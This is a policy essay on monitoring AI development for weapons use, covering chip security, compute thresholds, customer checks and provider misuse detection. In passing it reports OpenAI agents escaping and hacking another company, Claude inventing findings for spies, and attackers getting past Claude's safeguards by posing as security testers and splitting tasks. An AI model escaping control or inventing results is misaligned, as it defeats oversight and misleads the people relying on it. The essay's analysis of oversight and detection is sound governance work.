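Security features built into chips could provide the most exact information about what a chip is doing, because inspectors would no longer have to infer it from outside. The two most important features would be secure boot and confidential computing. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which could then record everything the chip runs. Confidential computing lets a chip process encrypted data without exposing it, so inspectors could test a model without being able to copy it and without the company seeing the test questions.

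With both in place, a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a particular model. Developers have already released a limited version of such certificates. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced forms of confidential computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues also discuss chips that would enforce rules, as well as check compliance, by blocking prohibited work. Making such chips tamper-proof is a major unsolved problem.

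Existing chip security features protect customers from ordinary hackers, but an inspector needs protection against the chip's owner, who has physical access to the machine and plenty of time. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024. Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation AI chips will be robust enough. Erben and colleagues write that the technology for a complete system of on-chip logs and inspections isn't available yet.

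Monitoring software inside the chip has a similar problem. Kimpson and colleagues cite a test in which a chip's own counters identified training with 98% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them.

Manufacturers could design better security into future chips, but they compete on speed and release dates, and adding security can make chips slower and delay their release. Many hardware flaws also cannot be fixed after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and until they were replaced, the old chips would keep working without the new safeguards.

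## Do limits on training compute pick out the dangerous models?

Even a perfect meter would only measure how much computing took place. To act on that figure, inspectors would also need to know how much training makes a model dangerous. Current laws set two rough thresholds, 10^26 FLOP in three American states and 10^25 FLOP in the European Union. Anthropic's recent figures suggest that the American threshold is already too high to cover many leading models, and neither threshold was designed to catch a small model built for one harmful task.

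### Why lawmakers count operations

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, sets out the case for thresholds based on training compute. Nobody can train a large model without compute. Developers can estimate the amount before they start, and an outsider can check it afterwards. A number of operations also leaves lawyers less to argue about than a term like "advanced".

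For a standard language model, the estimate takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a short piece of text, about three quarters of an English word. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 33 trillion tokens needs roughly 10^26 FLOP. The developer chooses both numbers in advance, so a regulator could ask about the model months before anyone can test it.

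Models trained with more compute have also been more capable. As training compute increases, models get better at predicting text they have not seen, following a smooth curve known as a scaling law. Practical skills improve less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero at arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A compute threshold can therefore pick out the models most likely to have skills that nobody has seen before, but it can't mark the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous.

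A high threshold spares universities and small companies, because a training run that large costs millions of dollars. It can also give defenders early warning, because new skills have tended to appear first in the largest models. This is a good reason to track frontier models even if the eventual attacker never trains one.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, the methods a developer uses to turn data and compute into a model.

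*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan expects a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that many Claude models used far less than that, and that outsiders usually overestimate the company's training compute.

This considerably weakens a 10^26 trigger. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the line, so Anthropic may well remain covered. But the duties to publish a release document and report incidents apply only to frontier models, and a record-setting model trained with less compute does not count. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports McCandlish's statement that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents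 escaped and hacked another company, outside the rules. A developer that never crossed the line would have no duties under the state laws.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. It reports that Anthropic's figure is low even though it includes the later stages of training. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that the word "most" is compatible with the strongest Claude models having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guessed that one of them, Fable 5, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods could reproduce it with about 10^26. If that is right, the American threshold is close to the compute needed to match a leading model from June 2026.

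The disclosure also casts doubt on one way of checking developers' declarations. When a company publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train a model from the model's test scores. If the company's methods are unusually efficient, the scores will be high for the compute used, and the estimate will be too large. A regulator using the same approach could suspect an honest company of hiding most of its training.

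### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls as follows:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ 6^t

A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, a roughly sixfold gain in efficiency each year. Other estimates of the gain are lower. MIRI's treaty proposal assumes it is threefold a year, and research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year.

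| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until it falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2.5-fold** | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | About 30 months |
| **Threefold** | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 25 months |
| **Sixfold** | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 15 months |

A company could buy 1,000 H100 chips for about $30 million. Running at 40% of their peak speed, the chips would take nearly eight years to perform 10^26 operations, so the company could not realistically train a model that needs that much compute today. At the sixfold rate, training a model of the same ability on the same chips would take about 16 months if the company started a year from now, and 80 days if it started in two years.

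These calculations are less reliable for much smaller runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a new design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times more efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times more efficient. Extending the sixfold rate for almost four years would bring today's 10^26 model within reach of the hypothetical drone start-up and its 64 chips, but that isn't a safe assumption because some of the savings would probably disappear at the start-up's scale.

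Limits on large clusters would not stop the search for better algorithms either. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued innovations used to train two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have produced about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalent chips, and MIRI's draft would let an owner keep 16 without monitoring. A laboratory might still need a large cluster to prove that an idea works at full scale, but a regulator who watched only large clusters would miss much of the early research. This helps explain why MIRI wants to prohibit the research.

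### How many models would each threshold catch?

If better algorithms keep lowering the compute a dangerous model needs, lawmakers could lower the threshold too, but it would then cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast how much compute the industry will have, how much of it will go to training, and how developers will divide that share among models of different sizes.

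| Threshold | Forecast number of models by the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| **10^25 FLOP** | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| **10^26 FLOP** | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts came out before Anthropic's disclosure. If other developers have also become more efficient, fewer models than expected may cross 10^26, even though more models will have the abilities lawmakers had in mind when they chose that threshold.

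An agency could probably cope with 165 models, since many would come from the same companies. It would struggle if the limit were low enough to cover the drone start-up. In May 2025, Epoch AI already counted at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, and fewer than half were notable enough for its main database. Officials would have to sort through hundreds of ordinary models to find one that steers an attack drone. They would have to learn that it exists some other way, because Epoch AI's count covers only announced models.

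Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the industry and covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would catch a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year, so an agency could plan its staffing. Although this threshold tracks the leading companies well, it is a poor way to track any particular danger, because it rises while the compute needed for a given ability falls. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold today. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year, so does the threshold. If efficiency also improves sixfold, another developer could match the model with a sixth of the compute, which would be a thirtieth of the new threshold.

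### Dangerous models that need little training

Biological design tools are models trained on DNA or protein sequences that predict how those sequences behave or propose new ones. Scientists use them to look for medicines, but someone else might use them to make a toxin or germ more harmful. These tools require little compute. For example, EvolutionaryScale, an American biotechnology company, trained ESM3, a protein model built for research, with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP in 2024. A thousand H100s could perform that many operations in about a month.

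ESM3 would have exceeded the 2023 federal order's separate threshold for biology, though the state laws leave out specialised models. A threshold for one field can be set low without covering every chatbot. A low threshold would still put university laboratories under supervision, and officials would need other checks on the materials and equipment used to turn a design into a substance.

Fine-tuning is even harder to capture with a compute threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new one only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Sixty-four H100s would need about 37 years to reach that threshold, but a group that fine-tunes an open-weight model on attack code might use a few machines for days. Neither forecast of model numbers counts fine-tuned versions separately, so the totals leave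 out the models a criminal is most likely to use.

Distillation raises a different problem, because one model copies a skill that another model used compute to learn. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that most estimates count only the final run of the main training stage. The EU also counts fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Its count would include the compute used to generate the stronger model's answers, but probably not the far greater amount used to train that model.

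A drone that recognises vehicles may need less compute than any of these. The Russian team that Anthropic described rented one computer with a graphics chip to train its models. A threshold low enough to include that machine would also include a large share of the world's students and hobbyists.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer can also divide one training run among many small sites, which makes the run harder to find because no single building looks large. This doesn't change the developer's legal duties, because the thresholds count a model's total operations wherever they take place.

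The proposed countermeasures mostly track chips and their owners instead of buildings. MIRI's draft agreement treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, even if they are in different places, and would have governments trace new chips from the factory. With a global register of the kind described earlier, officials could add up everything one company owns and ask what each part was doing. Baker and colleagues propose taps on the connections between machines in known data centres. These could show that two sites were exchanging the large volumes of data that joint training usually requires. Using more sites also involves more staff and landlords who might notice something.

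These measures make sense for a run that needs thousands of chips. They would do little about a group fine-tuning a downloaded model, because such a group has no reason to use more than one site.

### Should the threshold be lower?

Since June, Anthropic (2026) has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, down from the 10^26 it originally described as a starting point. Its *Advanced AI Framework* also limits the rules to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently and so has more of them below 10^26.

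David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is far too low. He puts leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher, and says large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In October he warned that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports.

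Sacks has a point about a compute threshold used alone, because the number of companies able to reach 10^25 will keep growing. His objection is weaker against Anthropic's published framework, which would exempt any company that met neither financial test. The gap he describes also looks smaller now that Anthropic has put most of its 2026 models below 10^26.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover many of the models that the state laws miss. But if efficiency grows sixfold a year, that change would offset only about 15 months of progress, so lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, however, would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

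### Testing what a model can do

Legislators could instead apply the rules to any model that shows a dangerous ability, however little compute was used to train it. Anthropic's framework suggests this may become necessary as training gets cheaper. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above that threshold.

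In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, a later stage in which they reward good answers. Kaplan objects that loss does not measure what the later stage adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

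Kaplan also worries that a company could make its model's loss look worse with almost no effect on sales, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. To lower its score on a broad test of ability, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie. That argument doesn't apply to a secret weapons project, which has no customers and could show inspectors a weak model while keeping a better one.

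Capability tests are most useful for open-weight models, because officials can download these models without the developer's permission. A result like CAISI's on GLM-5.2 can warn defenders, but police can't use it to find out who has downloaded the model. Officials also learn very little about a narrow model from a general test. Software that picks targets for a drone would fail such a test even if it picked targets well.

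### Looking at the company instead

Revenue and spending are easy to check in a large company's accounts. In an earlier transparency proposal, Anthropic suggested a trigger of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. Under both of the company's proposals, meeting either test is enough, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would be covered, whereas the state laws exempt it from most duties. The drone start-up, with about $2 million worth of chips, would fall short of the spending test by a factor of 500.

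Regulators could also count all the compute a company uses for research in a year, instead of the amount in one training run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning all consume it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two main inputs combine:

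rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, doubling research compute while labour stays the same speeds up progress by about 37%. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules restricting research compute. A leading laboratory would find it harder to stay below an annual limit on total research compute than below a limit on each training run. Someone adapting a finished model needs almost no research compute, so an annual limit would not affect them.

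| Trigger | Large laboratory | Private weapons-maker |
|---|---|---|
| **10^25 instead of 10^26 FLOP** | Covers more of its best models, for a year or two | Misses nearly all |
| **Within a factor of ten of the largest run** | Follows the leaders with a steady workload | Misses nearly all, and more each year |
| **Low threshold for biology only** | Adds little | Could reveal a firm training its own biological design tool |
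| **Tests of ability** | Work if inspectors get the real model | Warn defenders about open-weight models, without naming users |
| **Revenue or spending** | Easy to check | Misses all but the richest |
| **Yearly research compute** | Hard to stay below | Misses nearly all |

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute only as a first filter, with a way to update the threshold and closer examination of any model that exceeds it. This is sensible for a large laboratory, but it would exclude the drone start-up before anyone had asked what its model was for. Officials would need some other reason to look at the start-up, such as a report from a company that sold it parts or rented it a computer.

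## Can suppliers spot customers who are building weapons?

A group that stays below every compute threshold may still rent chips from a cloud company or pay to use a hosted model. The supplier then holds the group's name, its payment details and some record of its work. Firms that rent out chips usually know little about what their customers compute, but those that host models can often read what customers ask for. The hosts' published cases show that they catch weapons work, though sometimes late.

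### Know-your-customer checks for rented chips

A know-your-customer rule requires a supplier to identify its customers and report suspicious ones. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. A firm renting out chips would first confirm the customer's identity using registration papers or a passport, an address and a means of payment. It would then ask who owns and controls the customer, because a new company may be a front like the ones Aum used to buy chemicals. It could calculate the largest training run the job allows from the number of chips, their speed and the hours booked. If the job were big enough, or the customer's answers didn't make sense, the firm would report the customer to a government agency, which could compare reports from many suppliers.

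Suppose the drone start-up rented its 64 H100s instead of buying them. Its 45-day run would use about 69,000 chip-hours. The start-up would pass the identity checks because it is a real company with real owners, and if the supplier asked about the work, the start-up would say it was for crop inspection. These checks work best against customers who have to lie about who they are. The job would also be a thousand times too small to reach a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

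### From a cloud rule to an export rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines for American cloud companies. It would have required them to record each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and to identify any foreign owners. They would also have had to report foreign customers, but not American ones, who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. This reporting requirement came from Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

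The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the AI reports. The identity checks rested on an older order, but later federal rules on cloud customers were issued under export controls instead.

That same month, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which added a warning sign for exporters that rent out computing. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026. A January 2026 BIS rule made customer checks a condition of certain chip export licences. The buyer had to screen its remote users, and the applicant had to list any who were based, or whose parent company was based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

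A broader rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. A Chinese company can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting computing in a third country, and BIS (2026) wants to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions this way. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement can also apply when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

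"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be central issues in public comments, which close on 19 January 2027.

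The rule will push data-centre operators to find out who ultimately owns their customers, but it applies mainly according to a customer's nationality and scale rather than its purpose. A data centre may need a licence to serve a large Chinese drug company, while an American firm can rent the same chips to train a targeting system without triggering the rule. The limit is also high for weapons work, since 760 H100s could complete the start-up's training run in about four days.

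### What a chip-rental firm can see

A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses, when those chips are busy, how much data moves in and out, where people log in from and how the customer pays. It may be able to tell training from other work if the customer doesn't disguise it. It usually can't see what the model is for. Contracts often limit when staff may look at customers' files, and encryption or confidential computing can hide the files from the company.

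The case of the Russian drone team shows how much a supplier's ability to spot weapons work depends on seeing the customer's files. Anthropic found that the team had used footage of fighting in Ukraine to train software to recognise targets and sort them into "enemy" and "friendly". Those labels would have revealed the project's purpose. Without access to the files, the company that rented out the machine would have seen what looked like a customer training an image classifier, one of the most common jobs in machine learning. Anthropic, whose model wrote the code, discovered the project in an internal investigation.

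### How the hosts of models screen customers

Before a customer asks anything, a company that hosts a model can compare the customer's location, payment method and email address with those of accounts it has already banned. Anthropic also refuses to serve some countries. A determined customer can get past these checks with false identities or by buying access from a reseller. Anthropic found that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training its own models, with a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one large pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

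Once a customer starts work, automated classifiers scan their messages for signs of forbidden activity. A classifier is a program, often itself an AI model, that sorts text into categories and can block an answer or flag an account. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* that people then review flagged activity in context, because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or ban the user. After a ban, OpenAI looks for the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones, though users can appeal.

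Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 63,000 a day. That total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so it is almost no help in estimating how many customers were building weapons.

Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't keep their messages. Businesses use these agreements to protect confidential information, but the agreements also remove the record an investigator would need to connect requests made weeks apart.

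### An espionage campaign caught in progress

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed account of a provider noticing an attack. The attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group rather than private actors, but they came to Anthropic as customers, as a criminal group could.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its members told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

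The deception worked for a while, but the activity went on long enough to trigger detection in mid-September 2025. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the data. Afterwards the company improved its cyber classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

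The amount of activity helped Anthropic spot the group. At their peak the attackers made thousands of requests, several a second, which no human team could do by hand. Someone slowly designing a weapon would not produce such a spike. The attackers also had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes exaggerated or invented findings.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had given a more modest assessment. It counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024, and concludes that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods without gaining new offensive capabilities from its models. The two accounts are compatible, because the spies also relied mainly on existing public tools. They gained speed and scale from the AI, which was enough to let a few people do the work of a large team.

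### What Anthropic found in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes six cases of work on conventional weapons and five of biological research that could support weapons. In one biological case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The request and its link to a military institute worried Anthropic enough to investigate further. It found a reseller platform that served virologists in unsupported regions and had dozens of researchers as customers.

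Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days, and the researchers could still access Claude through partners with zero data retention agreements. The safeguards in the other cases also varied in effectiveness.

| Customer | Work done with Claude | How far it had gone | What the safeguards achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer** | Proposal for a system to intercept torpedoes | More than 200 pages, plus parts of the software | Investigators found the account and banned it |
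| **Chinese military researcher** | Software for choosing which air defences to suppress | 12 versions, with a scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan | Investigators found the accounts and banned them |
| **Procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau** | Buying goods with civilian and military uses through third countries | One order that the customer described as already shipped | A ban, and extra monitoring for new accounts |
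| **Bird flu researcher** | Planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals | Thousands of messages over several weeks, but still early plans | Classifiers kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| **Poxvirus researcher using a reseller** | A grant application | A complete draft in about an hour | The classifier let it through |
| **Two researchers studying venoms and toxins** | Designing new molecules, largely for medicine | Working software and progress reports | The classifier mostly let it through, by design |

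Anthropic does not claim that the biologists intended harm. It designed the classifier to stop novices from making known biological weapons, so the classifier largely didn't cover new research on toxins. The company also examined 30 days of use by institutions linked to hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The Moscow case was hard to spot for a different reason. Anthropic explains that requests for prices, tender documents and lists of suppliers each look ordinary on their own. Investigators could recognise the pattern only by reading them together with briefings in which the manager described the scheme as a way to evade European export controls.

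These cases show that a provider can find weapons work that no outsider had noticed, but not how often it does, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases from those it had caught. Most also involve people connected to a state, and private weapons-makers may behave differently. The freelance drone team and the ShinyHunters affiliates are among the few private groups.

### The voice-controlled rifle

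In early 2025 an engineer known online as STS 3D posted a video of a rifle on a motorised mount that he controlled by talking to ChatGPT. When he told it they were "under attack from the front left and front right", the rifle swung and fired what appeared to be blanks at the walls. He had no apparent links to the armed forces or defence companies.

OpenAI cut off the engineer's access. When Futurism, a technology news site, asked about the rifle, the company replied that it had "proactively identified" the violation and told him to stop before the inquiry arrived (Tangermann, *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that OpenAI said it had viewed the video, but the statement Futurism quotes doesn't mention it.

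OpenAI therefore knew about the rifle before that inquiry, but the statement doesn't make clear whether a classifier flagged the account or an employee saw the video. The video had spread widely on Reddit, so it is at least plausible that an employee saw it. If so, the case provides little evidence about whether OpenAI could find a similar weapon whose builder didn't publicise it. The builder already had a working rifle by the time he lost access.

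### A hundred weapon-builders among a billion users

Even a very accurate detector struggles when almost everyone is innocent. Imagine a service with a billion users, 100 of whom are building weapons. Its detector catches 99% of the weapon-builders and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 99 people and wrongly flag about a million:

share of flags that are right = 99 ÷ (99 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.01%

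Only about one flagged user in 10,000 would be building a weapon. Reviewing each flagged user for ten minutes would take about 167,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for more than 80 people.

A provider can add further checks that look only at flagged users. Suppose a second automated check examines each flagged user's whole history and keeps 95% of the weapon-builders and 1% of the innocent users on the list. Human investigators then spend an hour on each user still flagged, and keep 90% of the remaining weapon-builders and 0.5% of the remaining innocent users.

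| Stage | Weapon-builders still flagged | Innocent users still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector** | 99 | About 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Second automated check** | 94 | About 10,000 | 1 in 107 |
| **Human investigation** | 85 | About 50 | 63% |

The investigators would need about 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five people, and most of the customers they still suspected at the end would be building weapons. But the provider would miss 15 of the 100 weapon-builders.

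This result depends on each check using new information. If the second program reads the same messages as the first, it will probably flag the same innocent virologists, and far more than 1% of innocent customers will remain flagged. Investigators can do better by looking at who the customer works for, which accounts share a payment card, or whether the same person has returned after a ban. A zero data retention agreement or a reseller can hide that information.

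The 99% catch rate is also optimistic, because real weapon-builders try to avoid detection. If the detector caught only 10% of them, it would find ten and still wrongly flag a million people. If the service repeated the test each month and the errors were independent, it would raise about 12 million false flags a year, each of which could expose an innocent person's messages to a stranger.

Limiting who can use a dangerous capability may help more than improving the detector. If the provider offered its most advanced biology features only to a million vetted customers, the same detector would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. Anthropic now argues that such trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. But they protect only the restricted features, and a customer who fails the vetting can try another provider.

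### When should a provider call the police?

A supplier can ban a customer from its own service, but only the authorities can search a workshop. According to O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, the company's automated system flagged an account in June 2025 whose owner later carried out a deadly attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI closed the account after human review, but did not tell the police because the reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its checks for returning users had missed.

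In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account. This case concerned personal violence, but the old criteria would have been even less suitable for weapons development, because an engineer can spend months on guidance software before anyone has chosen a target.

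OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no earlier figure, so outsiders can't tell whether referrals have increased.

AI companies already report suspected child exploitation on a far larger scale. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. American law requires providers to send these reports to a single national centre, and much of the material is illegal in itself. Providers in the United States have no equivalent duty to report a customer who seems to be building a weapon, and software that steers a rocket may resemble software that steers a weather balloon. A duty to report every suspicion could overwhelm the police with false alarms, unless providers first narrowed down the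 cases as in the example.

### Models without a supplier

Providers can watch only their own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers rarely stay on one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. The Chinese military researcher whom Anthropic banned had also been running another model on an internal network and had connected the targeting software to it, so Anthropic could cut off access to Claude but not to that model.

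Suppliers can't use account checks, classifiers or reviewers to spot misuse of an open-weight model on a private machine, and the user can try to remove any built-in safeguards by training the model further. A company that offers an open-weight model as a paid service can screen its customers, but they can leave and download the same model.

AISI estimates that GLM-5.2, the Chinese model from June 2026, roughly matched the cyber skills of the best models from November 2025 to February 2026. The espionage group used Claude in September 2025, so a group with its own servers can probably now run a model at least as capable as the one those spies used. Its victims would have to detect the attack themselves.

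Developers also use hosted models to make open ones stronger. Anthropic found that Zhipu, the company behind GLM, had sent Claude more than 3.4 million requests over 17 days in June and July 2026, mostly to prepare training data. Before releasing its next model, Zhipu also tried to copy the cyber skills of leading American models. It gave up on Anthropic's best-protected public model and moved to others whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. In Anthropic's research, a model distilled from another model's answers could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when few of those answers dealt with such subjects, and the original provider's safeguards did not carry over.

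Anyone who rents servers to run the largest open-weight models will at least give the rental firm a name, but someone running a smaller model on their own gaming graphics card leaves no such record. If 40 of the 100 weapon-builders in the example did this, even a perfect detector at every AI provider would find at most 60. Some of those 40 might still need to buy explosives, chemicals or synthetic DNA from a supplier who could ask questions, but anyone planning a digital attack would not.

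## How can a weapons use be told from a civilian one?

If inspectors copied the hypothetical drone start-up's guidance model, they could not tell from the file whether its drones were going to carry cameras, parcels or bombs. The file would contain numbers that let a small aircraft recognise a vehicle and keep it in view. A crop-inspection firm might want that ability so its drones can avoid tractors, and a delivery firm might want it so its drones can land beside a van.

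### What the weights leave open

Other kinds of model are ambiguous in the same way. A model that finds flaws in software does the same work for a security tester as for a criminal, but the tester has the owner's permission and reports the flaws, while the criminal uses them to break in.

In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported changing the goal of their drug-discovery software from avoiding toxicity to seeking it. In under six hours the software generated about 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. The researchers did not make any of them. An inspection the day before the change would have found an ordinary tool for designing medicines.

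A dangerous ability is also weak evidence of why a developer built the model. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that few companies have a commercial reason to build a narrow tool for nuclear engineering. Developers make general models better at mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for those skills, and the models gain some knowledge relevant to weapons in the process.

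An inspection can still turn up damaging evidence, such as the Russian drone team's labels for enemy and friendly targets, which would be hard to explain if the model were meant for farming. But an inspection that finds nothing proves much less, because the owner could fine-tune the model the next day, keep a different copy elsewhere or connect it to a weapon later.

| What inspectors could examine | If the drones inspect crops | If the drones will attack vehicles |
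|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Recognise vehicles, people and obstacles | The same |
| **Training data** | Fields, farm machinery, power lines | Combat footage, labels for each side |
| **Later fine-tuning** | New crops and weather | Particular military vehicles |
| **Connected hardware** | Cameras and sprayers | Explosives and a way to set them off |
| **Orders and messages** | Survey routes, farmers' invoices | Chosen targets, instructions to strike |

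The evidence in the lower rows is stronger, but most of it appears late. Officials also normally need a warrant to read a company's messages, and they would need some grounds for suspicion to get one.

Training data may be the best compromise, since it exists early and can reveal a purpose. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that AI systems are built from familiar software and hardware, and that the data they learn from sets them apart. They suggest extending export controls to data that supports military surveillance and targeting. American munitions rules may already cover some of this data. Their account also shows the difficulty, since the personal data that companies collect to sell advertising, and use to train general models, could also help an army identify and follow people.

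### How treaties handle dual-use materials

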